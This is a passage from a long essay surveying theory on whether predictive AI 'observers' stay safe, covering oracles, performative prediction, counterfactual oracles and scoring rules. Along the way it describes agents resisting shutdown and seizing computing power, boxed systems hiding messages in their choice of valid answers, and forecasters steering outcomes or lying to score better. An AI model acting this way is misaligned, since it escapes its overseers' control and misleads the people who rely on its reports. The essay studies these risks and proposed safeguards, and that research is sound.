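Exploration can also be dangerous for the agent itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents guaranteed to perform optimally in the long run, in any world, must "try everything" again and again unless near-maximal rewards become available forever. Such an agent eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Orseau and colleagues, however, showed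 that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But people might set the trap, for example by planning to switch the agent off, and avoiding it would then mean resisting them.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that curiosity leads directly to power-seeking, even in an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth. Their argument uses "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes has two bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions, and conclude that as it learns, it maximizes an estimate of its empowerment.

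Their mathematics doesn't fully support this conclusion. In their main equation, the estimate equals the true empowerment minus a penalty for the difference between the agent's current policy and the best one. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks to zero and the estimate rises to the true value, but this doesn't increase the true empowerment or get the agent out of the cupboard.

A simpler argument supports their warning better. An agent can do more experiments outside the cupboard than inside, so one that chooses its actions to gain knowledge will usually try to get out. The argument applies only if the agent values future knowledge and has some choice about where to go. Hibbard's observer meets neither condition, because its score depends only on a finished record and its only output is a report.

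## Does it matter that the observer is a physical computer?

Hibbard's proof is about an equation that has no terms for the electricity a physical observer would use, the disks that would store its record, or the possibility that somebody unplugs it. A physical observer might benefit from more processors, and it might affect the world in ways other than through its report.

### Inside and outside the world

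*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the gap with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a detailed model of all of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can think about herself, and other things can alter her.

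Demski and Garrabrant call systems like Alexei "dualistic" and systems like Emmy "embedded". AIXI is dualistic. It considers every computable world, but no computer can run AIXI, so it can't appear in any of the worlds it considers.

Hibbard's observer is computable, so a candidate program could in principle describe a world with an observer in it. Otherwise it resembles Alexei, since its record arrives complete from outside and its search can take as long as it needs. A machine small enough to build would be in Emmy's position. It could not run any program that describes the whole world, so the true program would not be among its candidates, and Hibbard's limit on how often the learning rule prefers a longer program to the true one would no longer apply. Its record would also be vulnerable. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory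 is part of its environment, which can therefore modify it.

These problems make the report less accurate. More seriously, a physical predictor might try to improve its accuracy by changing the world.

### Would a predictor seize computing power?

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Omohundro's argument about seeking resources, which the chess robot illustrated, covers sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Predictors seem an obvious example, because more computation often allows better predictions. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* gives an extreme case, a game in which a predictor guesses the next symbol and an evader tries to produce a different one. For any limit on one side's computing time, some player on the other side, with enough extra computing power, can learn to beat every opponent within that limit.

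A predictor could also make fewer errors in a simpler world. *Simplifying the environment* proposes that making the world more predictable is another instrumental goal many AI systems might share. For example, a system that forecasts traffic would be more accurate if most roads closed.

Whether any of this gives a predictor a reason to act depends on how it works. Suppose a system has 100 forecasts to make and chooses its physical actions to minimize the total number of errors. With its present hardware, it would get 20 wrong. If it instead guessed the first ten by tossing a coin and used the time saved to get more processors, it would get about five of those ten wrong. If the new processors then halved its error rate to 10%, it would get nine of the other 90 wrong, for a total of about 14. This system would try to get the processors for the same reason that the coffee robot disabled its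 off switch. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which used the delusion box to feed itself an easy sequence, is another system that chooses its actions to reduce its errors.

For most neural networks that learn to predict text or video, the training program calculates how the error on each example would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It does not evaluate actions such as buying processors or closing roads. More hardware could lower the error, but the program does not compare the error with and without it.

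### Two ways of adjusting parameters

Even a system that only adjusts its parameters might affect its own hardware. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers "row-hammer", a fault in which rapid use of one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. He argues that the risk depends on how the training program finds its adjustments.

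Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and an intended error of (θ − 1)² + 0.5, which is lowest at θ = 1. When θ is close to 3, running the network happens to flip bits in the memory that stores the error, so the stored value is 0 instead of 4.5. Training by trial and error runs the network at many values of θ and keeps the one with the lowest stored error, so it will settle near 3. In a larger network, training could also find more reliable ways to corrupt the memory.

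Backpropagation, the usual method, derives the slope of the error from the formulas that define the network. At θ = 3 the slope is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, whatever the memory contains, so training moves θ back towards 1. Row-hammer could still corrupt the calculation of the slope, as Byrnes acknowledges, but training wouldn't systematically search for better ways to do it.

This protection covers only the adjustments that backpropagation makes. If developers train 50 networks and keep the one with the best measured score, that last step is trial and error and could select a network that corrupts its score. But 50 attempts are far fewer than the millions of adjustments in a training run, so a sophisticated exploit is much less likely to arise this way.

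### Could part of a predictor seek resources?

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* reconstructs a 2008 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, that applies even if the training procedure is harmless. Yudkowsky argues that predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next. Those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources. The part of the predictor that directs its attention will notice this and try to take control.

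Cohen and Hutter reply that this "attention director" would have to understand its choices as affecting the outside world, and would have little reason to. They compare two models it could have of its choices. In Model N, the effects of a choice end when the current computation ends. In Model M, a choice can also affect the world through the physical computer. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that calculations don't affect their surroundings. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will use it. Model N is also all the attention director needs, since its job ends when the prediction is complete.

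Model M needs more than the detailed model of Earth that a predictor of human affairs already needs. It also needs a rule for how a hypothetical choice would change one particular machine. The model of Earth includes the computer, but it describes only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the attention director would also need to know what would happen if the computer did something else. *Embedded Agency* shows why knowing one's own behaviour doesn't provide this. If Emmy is certain that she will take a $5 note, her probability of taking the $10 note instead is zero. The usual formula for what would follow from taking it, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), then gives 0/0.

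The reply is persuasive for a predictor whose data has never included its own effects. It is weaker if the data includes the results of earlier predictions, because Model N can't explain them. The debate about inner optimizers covers the separate issue of how likely training is to produce a goal-directed part at all.

### An oracle with no concept of "me"

Byrnes had earlier tried to deal with the whole problem by keeping the machine unaware of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a system that builds a model of the world by learning to fill in hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. The model may contain any fact about the machine, but it has no special label for "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions". If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project,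 but it won't conclude that it is that project.

People would get answers through a separate, simple program that searches the world model. To find a cure for cancer, the program would search for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. That scenario might describe a scientist combining two therapies, and doctors could then try the combination. The scenario might leave out a disastrous side effect, so people could also ask how the treatment works or how it would affect lifespans.

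Byrnes thought such a system would be about as safe as anyone could hope for. Self-preservation and manipulation seemed "completely out of the question" for a system that doesn't know it is a calculation on a physical machine. He argued that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person point of view, and compared this with David Hume's point that facts about what is don't establish what ought to be.

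A complication arises when people ask a second question, because by then newspapers have written about the oracle and the system's world model includes one. If people ask for the most likely cure for Alzheimer's disease, the system may describe a scenario in which the oracle in Mexico finds it, so the system has to predict its own answer. If it wrongly modeled that oracle as manipulative, its answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes considered this very unlikely, but suggested asking only about discoveries by people with no access to AI oracles.

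Byrnes gave three examples of systems that might work this way. The most theoretical was a computer with unlimited processing power and memory that weighs every possible program by its length and its fit to the data, as AIXI does. The others were a descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex. Programmers might also label every variable as information about either the world or the machine, then formally check that the two never mix. Information could still leak accidentally, for example through the timing of calculations.

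### What the commenters objected to

One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a large language model or an artificial neocortex might well develop a model of itself. Humans have a neocortex and are self-aware. Byrnes conceded that the example of the unlimited computer was also wrong. That computer picks a program to make its predictions, and the program might have a concept of itself even though the search that found it doesn't.

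Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness and still produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied by distinguishing two kinds of optimization. Bacteria repeat what happens to have worked, whereas people can plan something that has never happened before. Any physical system may show some of the first kind, but Byrnes thought that kind much easier to control than planning, which requires a model of the real world and of one's place in it.

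The commenter replied with a story about a program that tries to fill its memory with zeros. By chance, it discovers a security flaw that lets it write zeros elsewhere. It then floods computer networks to get more zeros back, and eventually produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The commenter admitted that this would take an enormous amount of luck. It would also take a program that tries things out on real hardware and keeps what works, which is learning by trial and error rather than by backpropagation on a finished record.

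In a more realistic version, which needs no clever program, several organizations run oracles and shut down the ones whose answers disappoint them. The remaining oracles will probably have whatever biases keep oracles running, such as a tendency to flatter their owners. Neither backpropagation nor the absence of a "me" prevents this, because people do the selecting.

Perhaps the best comment was that self-awareness is the wrong thing to remove. A system is an agent if its model includes its own possible actions and it chooses among them by their predicted consequences. A predictor wouldn't become an agent just by storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in its memory, and a system that chose its words for their effects would be an agent even without that sentence.

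Byrnes largely came to accept this view. In the 2021 post, he refers to "my bad old post on AI self-awareness" and says its first mistake was the term itself. He replaces the old distinction with one based on why each step of a calculation happens. A calculation is "4th-wall-breaking processing" if any step is more likely because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm, and "within-universe processing" if none is. Within-universe processing would run exactly the same way, for the same reasons, on an encrypted computer in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean.

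By then Byrnes also expected human-level AI to need reinforcement learning, not just prediction. A safe predictor would be only one component of such an AI, so proving it safe would be "an infinitesimal step" towards making the whole system safe.

### Could a model work out that it exists?

A capable observer could almost certainly learn that an observer exists. Hibbard's record may include engineers discussing the project, and removing every such clue would be hard. One commenter on the 2019 post had worked for a company that stripped personal details from advertising data until it met the European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

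A system that infers that an observer exists must take a further step to identify the observer's calculation as its own, and that step may or may not help it predict the data. Suppose a system learns while its record is still growing, and the record includes readings from the electricity meter in its building, which runs faster when the system calculates more. If the system can also read a count of its own calculations, a model that links this count to the meter readings will predict them better, so training will tend to produce that model. Hibbard's observer starts to calculate only after its record ends, so the meter readings in its record can't reflect its search unless the designers ran an earlier version and recorded that too.

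This kind of knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous. Byrnes imagines adding a network's own internal activity at one moment to the things it must predict at the next. The network might learn to predict itself fairly well without ever adjusting its activity to make the next prediction easier. It would then have self-knowledge in an ordinary sense, but its processing would still be within-universe.

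Byrnes doesn't think the barrier between the two kinds of processing is perfect, and offers humans as a counterexample. Some people suspect that the universe is a computer simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, processing that used to deal only with the simulated world now aims to affect the world outside it. But people already choose actions for their consequences, so they only have to consider consequences in a larger world. A pure predictor would first have to start choosing actions for their consequences, and Byrnes sees nothing in its training that would push it to do so. Byrnes calls this argument non-rigorous and is only slightly optimistic overall.

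### A computer with no output

The bunker became a practical question in a 2025 debate about a proposal by Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) describes a process that would compress a large body of data into a world model written in a language people can read, such as Python. The model would be "inert", with no agent attached. People would study it much as they study a huge computer program or a physics textbook, looking for ways to enhance human intelligence or to understand neural networks.

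A critic objected that a good model of the world has to include models of people, and that a simulated person might realize what they are and try to influence the world outside. On this view, anything that contains an agent becomes an agent itself. In response, Ruthenis asked whether a computer that perfectly simulates an agent is an agent to anyone outside it if it has no output, or if its calculations look like random noise to anyone without the key.

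The critic called it "a maximally handicapped agent" and granted that the disagreement was partly about words. Most people would still call an ordinary agent program an agent if its output were disconnected, because it would act if its output had any effect. Bengio and colleagues would say it has goals but no affordances. The label has no practical importance while the output stays disconnected. Once somebody connects a screen, a program that was planning can start to carry out its plans, whereas one that was only fitting a model to a record will display the model.

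A computer with no output is useless, so somebody will want to connect a screen. Ruthenis therefore suggested a box that produces only "proofs of work", a term in computing for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Software checks each answer, and a simple display shows only the valid ones, so an agent in the box could do useful work without sending anything else. If a task has several valid answers, the agent could still encode a message in its choice between them, just as it could by choosing between equally good programs in Hibbard's design. A rule that fixed the choice, or a strict limit on the answer's length, would greatly reduce how much information the agent could send this way.

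Proofs of work suit this arrangement because a program can check them without trusting whatever produced them. No comparable program can check a model of what people value, or a forecast of how a society will change over 20 years. Ruthenis also suggested leaving agents out of the data, since a model of physics and biology might be enough to develop new medical treatments. That precaution isn't possible for Hibbard's observer, because it has to learn about people.

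## What changes when reports influence later observations?

Hibbard's proof covers an observer that reports only once. But people would soon want an update, because a model of society from five years earlier would not include new laws, new technologies or whatever people did in response to the first report.

The proof still applies to each report, but not to the series as a whole. Over several rounds, the reports may move society towards a state that nobody chose. Comparing observers by their track records also means comparing the worlds their reports helped to produce.

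*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of influence its usual name in machine learning. A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol.

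### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to a changing world by retraining their models on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this as a loop. Developers fit a model, people act on its predictions, and the developers then fit a new model to the data that results. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from using it, each round sets

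θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

where the loss measures how bad each prediction was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the loop converges on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. It is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The other two terms depend on the loss function. γ is its minimum curvature, which sets how sharply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

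Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 8% plus one fifth of whatever chance the bank forecasts. For the squared error of a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and here ε is 0.2. If the bank starts by forecasting 50%, then 18% of borrowers default, and the retrained model forecasts 18%. The next two forecasts are 11.6% and 10.3%, and they soon settle at 10%. The forecast is then accurate and retraining no longer changes it, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

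The loop may never settle if people react too strongly. Suppose an epidemic forecast above 50% always leads to measures that prevent the epidemic, while after a lower forecast nobody acts and the epidemic always happens. Retraining will then switch between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the loop can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions about the loss or the world's reaction doesn't hold. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

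A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In the loan example, the honest forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the bank forecasts 0% instead, interest rates fall and only 8% of borrowers default, so the error is 0.08. The forecast is false, but it scores better because it makes the borrowers more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about "performatively optimal", and they prove that it can't be very far from a stable one if the model's effect on the data is weak. In this example, their theorem guarantees only that the two forecasts are within 20 percentage points of each other.

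Much research on performative prediction treats influence as something to manage or exploit. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that produce models that work well on the data those models induce. This aim is reasonable for a bank, but it would reward an observer both for making false reports and for changing the world.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

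Even an honest forecaster can have more than one accurate forecast to choose from. Suppose a bank's depositors read a forecast of the chance of a run this year. If the forecast is below 50%, most leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, many hurry to withdraw, and the chance is 95%. Either 20% or 95% would therefore be an accurate forecast once depositors read it.

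Their expected squared errors are different:

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

The forecast that causes the run has less than a third of the calm forecast's error. Let p be the forecast and q the real chance of a run after people have read it. The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the real chance, and it is zero in both cases because the two are equal. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1. If the calm forecast had been 3%, its error would have been only 0.0291, and it would have scored better than the one that causes the run. Among accurate forecasts, the one that makes the event most predictable therefore scores best, whether or not it leads to a better outcome for people.

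Whether this preference matters depends on how the predictor was produced. A learner that treats the world as fixed whenever it updates can settle in either the calm world or the panic, depending on its first forecast. If it starts at 30%, it sees runs at 20% of banks, moves to 20% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, it sees runs at 95% of banks, moves to 95% and stays there. It never compares the two worlds, so the lower error in the panic doesn't lead it to move there from the calm world. Once in the panic, it stays, because each year's record matches the forecast that helped to produce it.

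Suppose a regulator tries two simple predictors in separate regions, each with 100 banks, and keeps the one with the better record. One always forecasts a 20% chance of a run, and about 20 of its banks suffer runs. The other always forecasts 95%, and about 95 do. Their average squared errors are about 0.16 and 0.05, so the regulator keeps the second, even though its forecasts caused many more runs. Neither predictor planned anything or had a model of how depositors react, so the regulator's choice alone favored the predictor that caused more runs.

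Designers who ran several of Hibbard's observers and kept the one with the best score would make the same mistake. The program that best fits the calm region's record predicts a fixed 20% chance of a run and gives that record a probability of about 2⁻⁷². For the other region, a program that predicts a fixed 95% chance gives the record a probability of about 2⁻²⁹, roughly ten trillion times higher.

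Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run to study a forecaster that does take its own influence into account. In their version, the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast:

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but none has the lowest expected squared error. The forecast with the lowest error is 100%, which makes the real chance of a run 94.6% and the expected error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a self-consistent forecast of 10% or 90%. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for causing a run and for overstating how likely it is.

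Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never both scores best and matches the real probability. They also show that, for squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real probability is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of its influence. If changing the forecast by ten points moves the real probability by at most one point, the gap is at most five points. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from a large lie, but an observer whose reports guide governments might have a lot of influence.

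### Experiments on hidden incentives

The regulator's mistake can occur inside a training program. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small worlds in which a learner could improve its score by changing its own future data. They call this opportunity a hidden incentive if a learner wouldn't learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and experience. They tested which training methods would lead a learner to exploit it.

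In the simplest world, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lets the model predict the first number without error at the next step.

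Models trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model to reduce its current error, almost never learned to sacrifice accuracy on one number to control the other. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning neural networks. Several learners train side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to make this sacrifice. Shorter intervals between replacements also made it more common, because selection acted more often.

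The second world was a game that the learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next step's reward by a full point. The learner's objective counted only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. The basic learner almost never did without population-based training, but many learners trained with it cooperated, as if they were trying to increase their future rewards.

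Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learner's objective does. But cooperation also appeared when the researchers selected learners on the reward from a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now collecting the benefit. An experiment with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, supports this explanation. The learner ignored future rewards and had no competitors, but it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its behaviour, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, and it credited the current action with the reward for the previous one.

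This is a form of confounding, as when the surrogates' comfort seemed to cause distress. It also weakens the distinction between safe learners and dangerous selection, because a learner designed to ignore the future can still learn to influence it if its data doesn't separate the effects of its past and present actions.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the world at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, one of its competitors gets the benefit. In both small worlds, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

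Swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and people who liked the recommendations used the service more. The system's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Over a few hundred steps, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into the simulation. The additional drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak predictor may pass a test for steering that a stronger one would fail.

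Even where swapping works, it requires several similar environments that don't influence one another. A forecaster of bank runs could perhaps rotate among distant regions, but an observer that models a whole society has only one society to watch.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The bank-run forecaster can't benefit from causing a panic if its score comes only from forecasts that no depositor sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base their "counterfactual oracle" on this idea. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer goes only to an automatic system. That system waits to see what happens and then scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

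R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest answer as long as the answer can't affect the outcome. Erasure ensures that it can't. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If depositors who receive no forecast stay calm, it will answer 20%. Answering 95% would only lower its score, because nobody would read the answer in the one case that counts.

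Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and can send at least one message that would persuade people to release it. The counterfactual design removes the benefit of sending that message, because the oracle can't receive any reward once people have read it.

One drawback is that the answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the real profit is then 7.8 if people read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but this design doesn't train the network to find forecasts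 that remain accurate after people read them. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed well above zero on read ones.

People often want a warning to describe what would happen without it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future risk should ideally prevent what it describes. For example, an epidemic forecast is useful if it describes what will happen without new measures, even though the measures then make it false. The counterfactual oracle suits such questions but is less helpful to someone who needs to know what will happen after everyone has heard the forecast.

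The design also learns slowly. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle gets feedback on about one answer in a hundred, and people never see that answer. Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure would undermine the design, because the first oracle might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model that the oracle uses to choose its answers. People then get every answer, but there seem to be no real unread answers left to test that model against.

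A harder limit is that the oracle can only be asked questions whose answers an automatic system can check without help from people who have read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people will test the treatment even when they never see its answer. The need for automatic checking rules out a report on what people value, which is what Hibbard wanted from his observer.

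Not issuing a forecast can also affect what people do. If depositors expect a forecast every January and none appears, they may wonder why, and the oracle would correctly predict a reaction that has nothing to do with the bank. Routinely skipping forecasts would help, but people would then have to get used to making decisions without the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and scores the oracle on answers that people have read. The short list makes it hard for the oracle to send a persuasive message, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a single "yes" is enough to start a bank run.

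### Changing the scoring rule

Another approach is to let people read every forecast but score it in a way that still rewards honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is possible for events with two outcomes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. For any margin of error, however small, some scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast within that margin of the real probability.

The rule is impractical, however, because it makes accuracy much more important at some probabilities than at others. Suppose changing a forecast can change the real chance by up to the same amount, and the designers want a margin of 0.01. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, accuracy near 67% then matters about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near 50%. A model trained this way might forecast events with a chance near 50% very poorly. They prove that every rule that achieves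 such margins has a similar imbalance. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest, so it could favour the bank run.

With three or more possible outcomes, such as a bank surviving, failing or being rescued, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities as small as designers want. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the forecast with the best squared-error score was an average distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities.

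It may therefore be better to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses the epidemic that happens only if nobody expects it. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without social distancing and few cases with it, and both predictions remain true whatever the government decides. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home on their own initiative, the predictions must be conditional on that behaviour too.

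Conditional forecasts give a predictor a new way to cheat, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. *Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates this with a choice between two actions. Suppose a regulator can try to save a bank with plan A, which would work 50% of the time, or plan B, which would work 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, the regulator picks plan A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports a 20% chance for plan A, the regulator picks plan B and the false forecast is never tested. The expected score rises to −0.56 because plan B's likely failure is easier to predict.

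*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making two or more predictors compete by subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Suppose a second predictor honestly gives plan A a 50% chance, and the regulator relies on the more favourable forecast for each plan. The regulator then tries plan A, and the liar scores on average 0.22 less than its rival. Steering the regulator towards a more predictable plan would no longer help, because the outcome would be equally easy for both to predict. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models trained to compete in this way didn't learn to manipulate the decision, even when they had an incentive to. The same training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive did.

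Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct performative forecasts, even when the forecasts are conditional and a correct one exists. One of their remedies is to score only the difference between the forecast and the real probability. In the bank-run example, this score keeps (p − q)² and drops q(1 − q). Honest forecasts of 20% and 95% then both get a perfect score of zero, so the forecaster gains no advantage by causing a run.

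Nobody observes q directly, only whether a run occurred. With two similar banks and the same published forecast, one can multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, and the two outcomes are independent, then the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − q)². But panic at one bank often spreads to another, which breaks the independence assumption, and many important events have no second case. Even where the method works, it gives accurate forecasts the same score whether they lead to calm or panic, so people would still have to decide which accurate forecast they want.

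### Forecasts by language models

Language models now make forecasts about politics, economics and markets, but there is little evidence on whether their forecasts change the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that published forecasts can influence markets, but concludes that existing evaluations do not yet establish such effects. Some of these evaluations rely on simulations of past events, which a new forecast can't alter. Results from tests on future events are not yet available.

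*Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It gave three leading models information about the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs move prices and prices then change those beliefs, and had them forecast a market through periods of boom and bust. The information helped Gemini and GPT-5 correctly predict more often whether prices would rise or fall. Claude's results were mixed. When told only about the feedback mechanism, it began betting on a fall before the boom had ended and earned lower returns. The models were reasoning about other people's influence on prices, and whether a model would account for its own influence remains untested. As a next step, the paper suggests presenting the forecaster as a participant in the market.

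Researchers could test this directly with the coin toss that solved the surrogates' confounding problem. They would publish a model's forecasts for some randomly chosen markets, withhold them for others, and compare the outcomes. A difference would show that the forecasts influenced the markets, but not that the model had any incentive to use that influence. To test for an incentive, the researchers would have to train some models on the outcomes of their published forecasts and others only on the outcomes of unpublished ones, then check whether the first group's forecasts moved markets towards more predictable results. Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the danger by keeping the effects of a predictor's published answers out of its training.

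## Could training give an observer goals of its own?

Keeping the effects of answers out of training controls what the training procedure selects for, but not how the selected program works. Hibbard proved that his learning rule gains nothing from a false report, but the proof does not cover the program that the rule selects. That program may contain anything that helps to reproduce the record, including a search for ways to reach some goal. In Hibbard's design, the program is only text until the acting agent runs it. A neural network has no such inactive stage, because the trained network itself answers questions.

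### Many networks fit the same record

Suppose an observer must learn the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and its record settles 12 of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer the other eight, and all of them fit the record. Hibbard's exact rule chooses between them by program length, so a mathematician can prove things about the choice in advance. Training a neural network also favours some answers over others, but nobody has a formula that predicts which ones. The result depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the order of the data, among other things.

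*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two famous cases of networks that learned the wrong thing. A network meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. The X-ray network was unreliable at new hospitals, while the game agent remained skilled but pursued the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines this kind of failure in over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and finds that salient features drove the agents' behavior there.

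Those agents learned from rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that learn only to predict. Internally, it says, a large language model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. The paper argues that someone who knows only that a model learned to predict can't safely do anything with it, "since it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training data. Any case for trusting a trained observer therefore also needs an argument about what kind of network training tends to produce.

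### A predictor with its own reasons to be accurate

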